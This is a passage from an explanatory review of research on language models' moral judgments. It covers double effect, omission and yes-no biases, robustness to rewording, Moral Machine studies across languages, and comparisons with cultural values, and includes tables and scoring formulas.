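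To compare the models with people, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (12 points), slightly less with emotional detail (11 points), and least when the story spelled out the consequences (8 points). Most models responded most strongly to consequences, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationships.

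The next table compares four of the models with people. Agreement is the share of original stories on which a model's answer fell into the same category as people's (break the rule, keep it, or ambiguous). The correlations show whether the stories that shifted people's answers most also shifted the model's most.

| Model | Agreement, original stories | Correlation, consequences | Correlation, emotion | Correlation, relationship |
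|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes 2.5, a small older model, agreed with people least on the original stories, but its judgments shifted most like theirs in two of the three variations. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model that agrees with people on the original stories may still disagree with them about what should change the answer.

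The conclusion is plausible, but the survey was too small to establish it. Each participant saw only one version of each story, so at most about 33 people judged each version. When opinion is evenly divided, a shift estimated from two groups of that size has a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the shifts themselves. So even a model that perfectly reproduced the true human shifts could show a low correlation. With 20 stories, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only three of the twelve in the table do.

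The variation about consequences may also change more than the researchers intended. They meant to make the existing benefits of breaking the rule explicit, but preventing further crimes is a new benefit. Someone who weighs outcomes should be more willing to kill the leader in that version, so a shift in the model's answer does not show that presentation swayed it.

None of the three variations tests the principle of double effect, because they do not change the structure of the action. The variation in relationships is relevant to Martin's objection that Mikhail's rules ignore who the victims are. Most models showed the partiality towards relatives that Martin had pointed out in people, and they could have learned it from text.

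### Does a model add up good and bad acts?

A grammar combines parts into a whole, so another question is how models combine moral considerations. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a model's judgment of a person compositional if it follows from the model's judgments of each thing the person did. They tested ten models for this: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max.

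Each model first compared many pairs of people, each described by one of 229 acts, and chose the morally better person in each pair. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by whom they beat. They then repeated the procedure with 160 people described by two acts each. The sum of the two acts' individual ratings explained 73% of the variation in these people's ratings.

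Simply adding up the ratings failed to predict the models' judgments in one respect. The researchers compared people who had shown one extreme virtue (such as running into a burning building to save a stranger) and committed a minor wrong (such as punching a friend in an argument) with people who had shown two minor virtues (such as returning a lost wallet). The two groups had almost the same summed ratings, so an additive judge should have found them about equally good. But all ten models preferred the people with the extreme virtue, by an average of 35 Elo points. By the usual formula, that lead means winning about 55% of the comparisons, so the preference was consistent but small.

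The researchers also gave 25 people ten of the comparisons. When one person's acts were clearly better overall, 91% of the participants' choices matched the models' preference. In five comparisons between an extreme virtue with a minor wrong and two minor virtues, only 62% did, but all ten models favoured the same person each time, so they matched the majority without reproducing people's disagreement. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because companies train their models on overlapping text. Every question was about which of two people was better, so the study shows how models rank people but cannot show a difference in level, such as how often a model would call an act permissible.

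The more important question for moral grammar is how considerations combine within a single act. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words and differ in who was hurt only because of the word order. Similarly, Switch and Loop contain the same five rescues and the same death. A judge who only added up good and bad events would have to treat the two cases alike, whereas the principle of double effect depends on how the events are connected. Zhang and colleagues combined separate acts by the same person, so a model could do well on their test whether or not it represented how events within an act are connected.

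### Groups of models accept more harm

The same model's level of acceptance can change. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model rated dilemmas from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma for six rounds.

In personal dilemmas, where the agent directly harms someone, models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups than alone. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups overall and 5.2 times as high for Gemma 3. GPT-4.1's ratings changed significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those in which the agent flips a switch.

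So ratings rose more in some dilemmas than in others after discussion. If the models started out more reluctant in personal dilemmas, as people usually are, the gap between the two kinds of dilemma narrowed. A researcher who tested only single models would misjudge both the level and the pattern of a group's answers. The study did not test whether one model reconsidering its answer alone for six rounds would change in the same way, so the change might come from prolonged deliberation rather than discussion.

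Human groups also accept more sacrifices than individuals do. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues, which used Gawronski's method to separate the three tendencies behind such answers and found that people in groups differed from individuals only in giving more weight to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues did not test people, but they looked for the same explanation in models and found that the explanation varied from one model to another.

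Their evidence about the reasons is hard to interpret. They report that groups became more impartial, meaning more equally concerned for everyone affected. But in their figures for six individual models, impartiality did not rise significantly in any model and fell significantly in three. Willingness to harm some people to help others rose significantly in five. On these figures, the groups mainly became more accepting of harm as a means to an end, which the principle of double effect forbids.

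### A sharper test of double effect

Researchers could combine the strengths of these studies by rewriting Ned's and Oscar's stories in many unfamiliar settings. In each pair of stories, someone would redirect an existing danger towards one person, and the only difference would be whether that person's body stops the danger. The stories would not call anything a means. Other versions would add personal force, and people would judge the same stories as the models.

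The number of stories would matter more than the number of answers, because repeating a story adds nothing if the model always answers it the same way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point gap, the size found for Ned and Oscar, researchers would need about 140 stories of each kind, or fewer if they analysed them as matched pairs. A model that had only memorized the usual answers to trolley problems should show the gap in trolley stories but not in the new settings, while one that worked out the role of the harm in each story should show it in both, even if it accepted far more sacrifices than people do.

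## Do models' judgments survive rewording?

In Mikhail's theory, a verdict depends on the act tree, so two descriptions of the same action should get the same verdict. For example, someone who says she approves of turning the trolley should also say she does not oppose it. But a small edit that changes what the agent did may require a different verdict. Researchers have found that some language models change their answers when only the wording has changed, while others keep the same answer when a change in the action calls for a new one.

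### Models that say "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's and models' answers to realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Cheung and colleagues call this omission bias, although the term usually refers only to judgments about harm.

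404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same preference for inaction and a second bias, towards answering "no". Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it. Someone who prefers inaction would stay on the call both times, answering "no" to the first version and "yes" to the second. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both, which means staying on the call in one version and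 leaving it in the other. 404 Media reports that the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Cheung and colleagues concluded that both biases probably came from fine-tuning.

A model could answer "no" too often because it is biased towards that word, because of where the word appears in the question, or because it tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Reversing the question does not show which of these is the cause.

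### Twelve versions of one question

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) presents a method for separating these possibilities, using 20 dilemmas based on Cheung and colleagues' materials. A simpler dilemma illustrates the method. A driver has hit a deer, which is lying badly injured on the road, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's go-ahead. The model must say whether it approves of having the friend kill the deer or, in other versions, whether it opposes this. The method also swaps the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions, which makes four versions. The table shows an invented model's answers to each.

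| Question | Order of the options | Says "yes" | Favours killing the deer | Picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Average | | 40% | 70% | 60% |

The averages show that this model favours killing the deer, answering "no" and choosing whichever option comes first. The last two biases cancel out when "yes" is printed first. A researcher who always used that order would see only the first and third rows. The model favours killing the deer 70% of the time in both, so it would appear to have neither bias.

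Huang scores each lean from −1 to 1, which amounts to:

pull = 2 × share of answers in that direction − 1

For the invented model, the pull towards "yes" is 2 × 0.4 − 1, or −0.2, and the pull towards the first option is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or +0.2. The usual test always puts "yes" first, so it measures only the sum of the two pulls, which is zero.

Eight more versions replace "yes" and "no" with the letters "A" and "B". They vary which letter means "yes", which letter is printed first, and, again, whether the question is about approving or opposing. If the invented model merely favours the word "no", its bias should disappear, because that word is no longer an answer. If it tends to reject whatever the question proposes, it should keep choosing whichever letter stands for "no". Huang calls the second tendency attachment to a verdict.

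### What Huang found in newer models

Between June and August 2026, Huang collected 1.35 million answers from ten models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna; and Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Huang tested most of the models at several settings for how much to reason before answering.

The largest yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their positions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, its score on the usual test moved 0.70 towards zero. Changes in word bias accounted for 0.52 of this shift, and changes in position bias for 0.17. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated a small bias towards the second option but left the word bias in place.

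Several newer models had the opposite problem. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 on the usual test, but the versions with letters showed a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. High reasoning effort reduced this to +0.22. The pull also fell, to between 0.07 and 0.13, when Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". A pull that small could be due to chance.

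These results are consistent with Cheung and colleagues' finding that the models of 2024 answered "no" too often. But they show that this bias is not a fixed trait of language models, and that much of it can come from the form of the answer rather than from a moral preference. They don't settle whether the models have an omission bias, because the balanced versions change how the model has to answer, not what the agent does.

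Huang also asked most of the models to say in their own words what they would do. A Claude model and a GPT model then classified the 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both classified, and never gave opposite verdicts. The ranking of dilemmas from these replies was close to the ranking from a separate set of rating scales (median correlation 0.87). So a model's answers can be fairly consistent when it doesn't have to choose between two words or letters.

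Models may still disagree with each other even when their judgments are consistent. On a scale from −1 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash rated an action in a dilemma about Rwanda at +0.99, while the average across models was −0.67. Gemini's written answers defended the same choice.

### Omission bias across framings

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), the source of the deer example, tested for omission bias by changing what happens if the agent does nothing. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model has to say whether the driver will have him kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the model has to say whether the driver will stop him. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, two "yes" answers as action bias, and one of each as a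 consistent preference about the outcome.

They tested eight models on 218 such pairs. Only the two Qwen3.5 models are from 2026.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
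| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The two smallest Gemma and Llama models gave consistent answers less than half the time, which is worse than chance. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the least omission bias, but was the most inclined to intervene in both versions.

These levels are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of philosopher, and kept only the scenarios on which the five disagreed. Average omission bias was about 30% in those scenarios and 17% in a random sample of the full set.

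A more serious problem is that "no" means doing nothing in both versions, so a model that simply favours "no" would appear to have omission bias. The researchers could separate the two biases by also asking whether the driver will let the friend go ahead, where "yes" would mean doing nothing.

Even a true preference for inaction would not show that a model lacks a moral grammar. Telling a friend to kill a deer and failing to stop him are different actions with different act trees. Someone who thinks it wrong to interfere can consistently answer "no" to both questions, even though the two answers lead to opposite outcomes. This pair of questions tests whether a model distinguishes acting from not acting. Questions worded with "approve" and "oppose" test whether its verdict on a single action stays the same.

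Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the models to reason before answering. Asking them to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle first, reduced omission bias on average and made answers more consistent, but increased action bias. Asking for a tentative answer and then an argument against it increased omission bias, as did asking the models to imagine the reversed situation. The researchers suggest that a model that has already chosen inaction may then generate justifications for it.

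### Small edits that change the meaning

A model can also be too consistent. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered the meaning of 30 one-sentence scenarios from earlier research by changing a few words in each, or even one letter. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the edited sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They gave both sets to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

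| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, edited | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

When "wrongfully convicted" was changed to "rightfully convicted", people's average rating for campaigning to release prisoners fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's hardly moved, from 3.86 to 3.81. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize from similar wording rather than similar meaning. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a comparable shortcut in an older model, BERT, which tended to accept that one sentence followed from another if it contained the same words.

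The near-perfect correlations on the original sentences are evidence that the models could tell good acts from bad ones, but not much evidence that they could make finer distinctions. People rated every original act either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A calculation from the published averages shows that a judge who gave all the good acts one rating and all the bad acts another would have had a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings.

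Some of the edited sentences are also strange. One person closes an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and another helps a neighbour paint his dog. The instructions said that odd words were not mistakes, but a model may still have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame". That explanation doesn't fit the prisoner example, where both sentences make sense. Each of the four models dates from 2024 or earlier, or builds on a model that does. In Sauter and Schirmer's more recent study, models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did change their answers when the story changed, though the edits were larger.

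### Noise or no judgment?

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, studied dilemmas about self-driving cars and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". Whether a wording effect is that damaging depends partly on how often a model changes its answer when the wording stays the same. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested models on 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit. Superficial edits reversed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% range for identical text. Changing the story's point of view reversed 24.3%, which is more than noise. These reversals are not necessarily mistakes, since it is reasonable to trust a story less when one party to the conflict is telling it.

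Asking a model the same question many times can give a precise answer that holds for only one wording. For the typical model setting in Huang's study, random variation between repeats explained only about 10% of the variation in ratings across different forms of a question.

A wording effect can still be compatible with a stable judgment. Huang found that wording mattered most where a model was nearly undecided, and described this with a curve that has roughly this form:

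probability of choosing the action = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = (stance ± m) ÷ s

The stance comes from the rating scales, m is the push from the wording, and s is smaller for a more decisive model. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the stance is 0.1, the probability is 82% when the wording pushes towards the action and 38% when it pushes against it. If the stance is 0.9, the probability is at least 97% either way. The same push changes the likely answer only when the stance is 0.1.

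This also means a small effect does not prove that a model is robust. Gemini 3 Flash showed little bias mainly because it was nearly undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, was nearly undecided on 17, and its answers still hardly changed with the wording, which is good evidence of robustness.

Linguists would attribute such wording effects to performance and ask whether the underlying competence is intact. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model's failure is evidence that it lacks a competence only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. By contrast, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models give no reason to distinguish competence from performance as linguists do for people. People struggle with sentences with clauses nested inside clauses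 because they run out of working memory. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change a model's behaviour on these sentences.

The results on reasoning weaken this argument, at least for moral questions. Extra reasoning greatly reduced the biases in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as expected if they interfered with a judgment the model could otherwise make. But the word still biased Sonnet 4.6's answers after extra reasoning, and some of Lee and colleagues' prompts made answers less consistent. So extra reasoning does not always reveal an underlying judgment, and may sometimes create a new one.

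*XCOMPS* (2025) proposes measuring competence directly, by examining a model's internal activity instead of its answers. This could show that a model represents the difference between a means and a side effect, but not that the difference affects its verdicts, as it must if the principle is operative.

For moral grammar, the best test is whether a model's distinction between two cases survives a change in wording. Suppose a model accepts Ned's sacrifice 60% of the time and Oscar's 76% of the time in one wording, and 40% and 56% in another. The second wording lowers both rates by 20 points but keeps the 16-point gap. If it instead gave 56% for Ned and 40% for Oscar, the model's ranking of the two sacrifices would depend on the wording. Huang's correlation of 0.87 shows that models rank very different dilemmas fairly consistently, but two similar cases could still swap ranks.

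People's answers also depend on wording, as Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the 600 patients showed. They can also change when the question is repeated, as happened when Winking and Koster interviewed the Nicaraguan villagers twice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet. It adds that experimenters often give people instructions, practice and attention checks but give models only the question. Huang gave the balanced versions only to models, so it is not yet clear whether people's yes-no gap is smaller because their judgments are steadier or because several biases cancel out.

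## The same dilemmas put to models in over 100 languages

Translating a dilemma doesn't change the action it describes, so a model that judged only the action would give the same verdict in every language. But if models absorb the culture of the texts they learn from, a model should, for example, judge a little more like Japanese people when it answers in Japanese. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) began with this hypothesis in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*. They took their dilemmas from a survey about self-driving cars, as several other teams have done.

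### What the Moral Machine survey measures

Edmond Awad and other researchers published the Moral Machine survey in 2018, two years before the trolley survey of 42 countries. Visitors to their website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million of these decisions. The cases varied nine factors. Six concern who the potential victims are: humans or pets, more or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The other three are whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

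The researchers measured each preference by an effect size, the difference between how often people spared one kind of character and how often they spared the other. For humans over pets, it was about 0.6. When a case sets humans against pets, the effect size converts to a percentage like this:

share who spare the humans = (1 + effect size) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 80%

People around the world tended to spare humans, larger groups and the young, but the strength of these preferences varied between countries.

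People's preferences in the survey vary by country, so its cases can show whether a model's answers vary in the same way. However, the cases do not test the means/side-effect distinction. If the group in the car's path vanished, the other group would still be safe, so every death is a side effect by Thomson's test. A model could therefore match people's answers perfectly without distinguishing Ned's case from Oscar's.

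### Takemoto's test and its flaw

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) presented up to 50,000 of these cases, in English, to each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The two GPT models' preferences were closest to people's. GPT-4's preferences mostly had the same direction as people's but were stronger. Takemoto suggested that Western training text might explain the stronger preferences, since earlier research had linked the preference for saving more lives to individualism. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models and reported effect sizes above 0.9 for GPT-4's preferences for sparing humans and larger groups, compared with about 0.6 for people.

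Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that Takemoto's program had distributed the characters unevenly between the two options, "Case 1" and "Case 2". Case 1 saved the larger group about three times as often as the smaller one, and the labels for passengers and pedestrians never changed. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to hold strong moral views. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's apparent preferences reversed.

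Oh and Demberg then balanced the cases and tried 16 versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of cases, but even a model that gave its usual answer 88% of the time, whatever the prompt, would give the same answer to all 16 only about 13% of the time (0.88¹⁶). Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, so it had at least two stable preferences. Three smaller models gave the same answer to all 16 versions in under 2% of cases, so they had few stable preferences or none.

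Vida and colleagues gave versions of Falcon, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and MPT Moral Machine cases in the survey's ten languages. The models' preferences differed from people's and changed with the language. Llama 3 tended to save the smaller group, but bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that it saved the larger one. One possible reason is that Vida and colleagues told the models to choose a scenario without saying whether that meant choosing who would live or who would die. A model that misread the instruction would appear to have the opposite of its real preference.

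### How close models came to people in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, MultiTP, in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 English cases covering the six factors about the victims and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. Presenting each case with the options in both orders avoided the flaw in Takemoto's test and brought the total to 98,440 questions. To discourage refusals, they had the model complete a sentence about whom the car "should save". The 19 models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi.

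They scored each model by its distance from people's answers:

misalignment = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

Each d is the difference between the model's and people's preference on one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score runs from 0, for a perfect match, to √6, or about 2.45. The human answers were grouped by country and the models' answers by language, so for a country with several languages the researchers averaged the scores, weighting each language by its number of speakers.

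The table shows the calculation for Llama 3.1 70B, using its average preferences. The figures for people are approximate because they come from bin Ahmad and Takemoto's rounded worldwide effect sizes.

| Preference | People | Llama 3.1 70B | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Young over old | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
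| Fit over unfit | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Women over men | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| High status over low | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.000 |

The squares add up to 0.105, so the distance is the square root of that, 0.32. Nearly all of it comes from the model's preference for saving women. The model's published score is higher, at 0.55, because Jin and colleagues measured the distance in each language before averaging. If a model favours the young too much in one language and too little in another, the errors cancel when its preferences are averaged, but both still add to its average distance.

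Llama 3.1 70B was the best of the 19 models, followed closely by Llama 3 70B (0.56) and Llama 3 8B (0.57). GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o Mini was last with 1.45. Jin and colleagues concluded that very few models came close to people.

These scores are hard to interpret. On the same human figures, a program that flipped a coin in every case would score about 0.53, roughly as well as the best model, while one that always made the choice most people favour would score 0.79, about the same as GPT-4. The measure therefore penalizes a model for being more decisive than the public, even when it sides with the majority on every factor. Jin and colleagues also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which can make a slight leaning look like certainty. They attribute GPT-4o Mini's poor score of 1.45 mainly to extreme answers, but those alone can't produce a score that high. The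 model must also have gone against the majority on some factors, unless refusals distorted its score.

### Did less-used languages do worse?

Jin and colleagues found no sign that models matched human judgments less closely in languages with fewer speakers. For every model, the correlation between misalignment and number of speakers was close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B had misalignment scores of 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.38 in Chinese, but 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

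The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a model was trained on, though. Hindi has far more speakers than German but much less text online. A model with little ability in a language could also score well by guessing. In a group of 17 languages that includes Luxembourgish, Thai and Zulu, Llama 3.1 70B chose to save the fitter people only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Poor translations could have had the same effect. Paid online workers checked the translations in 44 of the languages and rated most of them well, but several languages had only one checker.

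Distance also cannot show whether a model follows local culture. Suppose that 80% of people in one country would save the young and 60% in another. A model that chose the young 90% of the time in the first country's language and 70% in the second's would be off by 10 points in both, but would reproduce the 20-point difference between the countries. A model that chose the young 70% of the time in both languages would also be off by 10 points in both, but would show no cultural difference.

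### Whose values do newer models share?

Researchers who ask whether models have Western values often use the label WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in many countries, and found that GPT-3.5 agreed most with WEIRD populations. Its WEIRD populations include Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong, so wealth and education may matter as much as being Western.

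Two studies of newer models used moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed. It sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Kirgis (*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025) had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of wrongs, such as a student copying answers in an exam. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. American liberals differ from conservatives in roughly the same way, so "American values" is too broad a description of what these models share.

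Kirgis also found that the more capable models from most developers were further from the public. This seems to conflict with bin Ahmad and Takemoto's finding that larger open models were closer to people. But most of the smallest Llama models in their study were further from people than random answers would be, with distances between 1.2 and 1.6 compared with about 1.1. As models get larger, they may first move closer to people because they understand the question, and then move away as their preferences become stronger than people's.

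Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested whether a model's country of origin affects its answers. They gave two questionnaires to ten American models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, and ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. One questionnaire covered moral foundations, and the other came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether acts such as divorce can be justified. The researchers adjusted for each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, then compared the pattern of the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

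All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. On the moral foundations questionnaire, this was because the models and Americans both rated care highest of the foundations, while Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the models' answers, like those of Americans, were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex and less accepting of corporal punishment than those of Chinese respondents.

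In the moral foundations data, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, perhaps because the Chinese respondents differed more among themselves. So some of the resemblance to Americans might appear in any set of averaged answers, but it was much stronger in every model than in the Chinese average.

### Can the language or a stated nationality change the answer?

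Haslett and colleagues also varied the language of the questions, and told each model in some runs that it was Chinese and in others that it was American. Both changes moved the answers slightly in the expected direction. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was about 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Asking in the respondents' language raised the similarity by about 0.04, and so did telling the model it had their nationality.

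A model can read a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) measured the effect of each language separately. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Grok 4, were told which language to reason in. They judged 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas, each in English and Chinese. Switching the language of the story shifted the share of narrators a model blamed by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while switching the language of the reasoning shifted it by 7.2 points. One of the instructions for Chinese reasoning told the model it was a native Chinese speaker, so part of the larger effect could come from the stated identity, though stated identity had little influence in Haslett and colleagues' study.

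These shifts do not show that the models moved closer to Chinese values. Most models became more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. But in English they were already more lenient than people, and people had blamed the narrator in half of the Chinese dilemmas. To test whether the models moved towards Chinese opinion, researchers would need people in both countries to judge the same stories.

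*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduces UniMoral, a dataset that makes such comparisons easier. It contains people's choices and reasons for the same dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Speakers of all six languages put a high value on acting with good character. Spanish speakers also stressed the good of the majority, Russian speakers stressed rules, and Arabic and Hindi speakers stressed rights. But a Llama model wrote most of the dilemmas in English, based on classic psychological tests, and the rest came from Reddit, so the data may miss conflicts that are rare in English-speaking countries. Kumar and Jurgens also tested three language models on tasks such as predicting what a person would choose. Implicit moral context helped the models, but Kumar and Jurgens concluded that the models still needed more specialized methods.

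Farid and colleagues found less variety in models' reasoning than Kumar and Jurgens found in people's. Reasoning about the greatest overall good dominated in five of the six languages Farid's team tested. The exception was Hindi, where reasoning about duties dominated. The two studies used different dilemmas, so the comparison is rough.

More detailed instructions can move models further. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to bring seven downloadable models, including Phi-4, closer to the judgments of people in 20 countries on the MultiTP cases. A paragraph describing a country's values had almost no effect. They had more success when the model answered as a panel for each country, made up of a young, a middle-aged and an older person and a typical citizen, all based on survey data. A program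 then combined the four answers with the panel's earlier decisions. This reduced misalignment by 10 to 24% in six of the models and by 3% in the smallest.

Some of that improvement may come simply from averaging several answers, which makes extreme preferences milder. Milder preferences score better on this measure whichever country they are supposed to represent. A simple check would be to score the panel for Vietnam against German people's answers. If it scored nearly as well as it does against Vietnamese people's answers, the panel would mostly be correcting the model's overconfidence.

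### Three explanations for similar answers

Models' answers vary between languages, but often less than people's answers do, or in different ways. There are three main explanations for what stays the same. Human moral judgment may have a shared structure that is present in text in every language. English may make up so much of the training text that a model applies what it learned from English in other languages. Or the developer may have fine-tuned the model to give certain answers.

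| Explanation | Where people everywhere agree | Where countries disagree | What should change the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared human structure | Models agree too | Models follow the local view in each language | The language of the question |
| Dominance of English | Models agree too | Models side with English speakers in every language | More training text in other languages |
| Fine-tuning | Models agree if the developer rewarded it | Models side with the developer's guidelines in every language | Another round of fine-tuning |

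Most of the models choose to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. All three explanations predict this pattern, so it does not establish the shared structure that a moral grammarian might see in it. Only dilemmas on which countries disagree can distinguish between the explanations.

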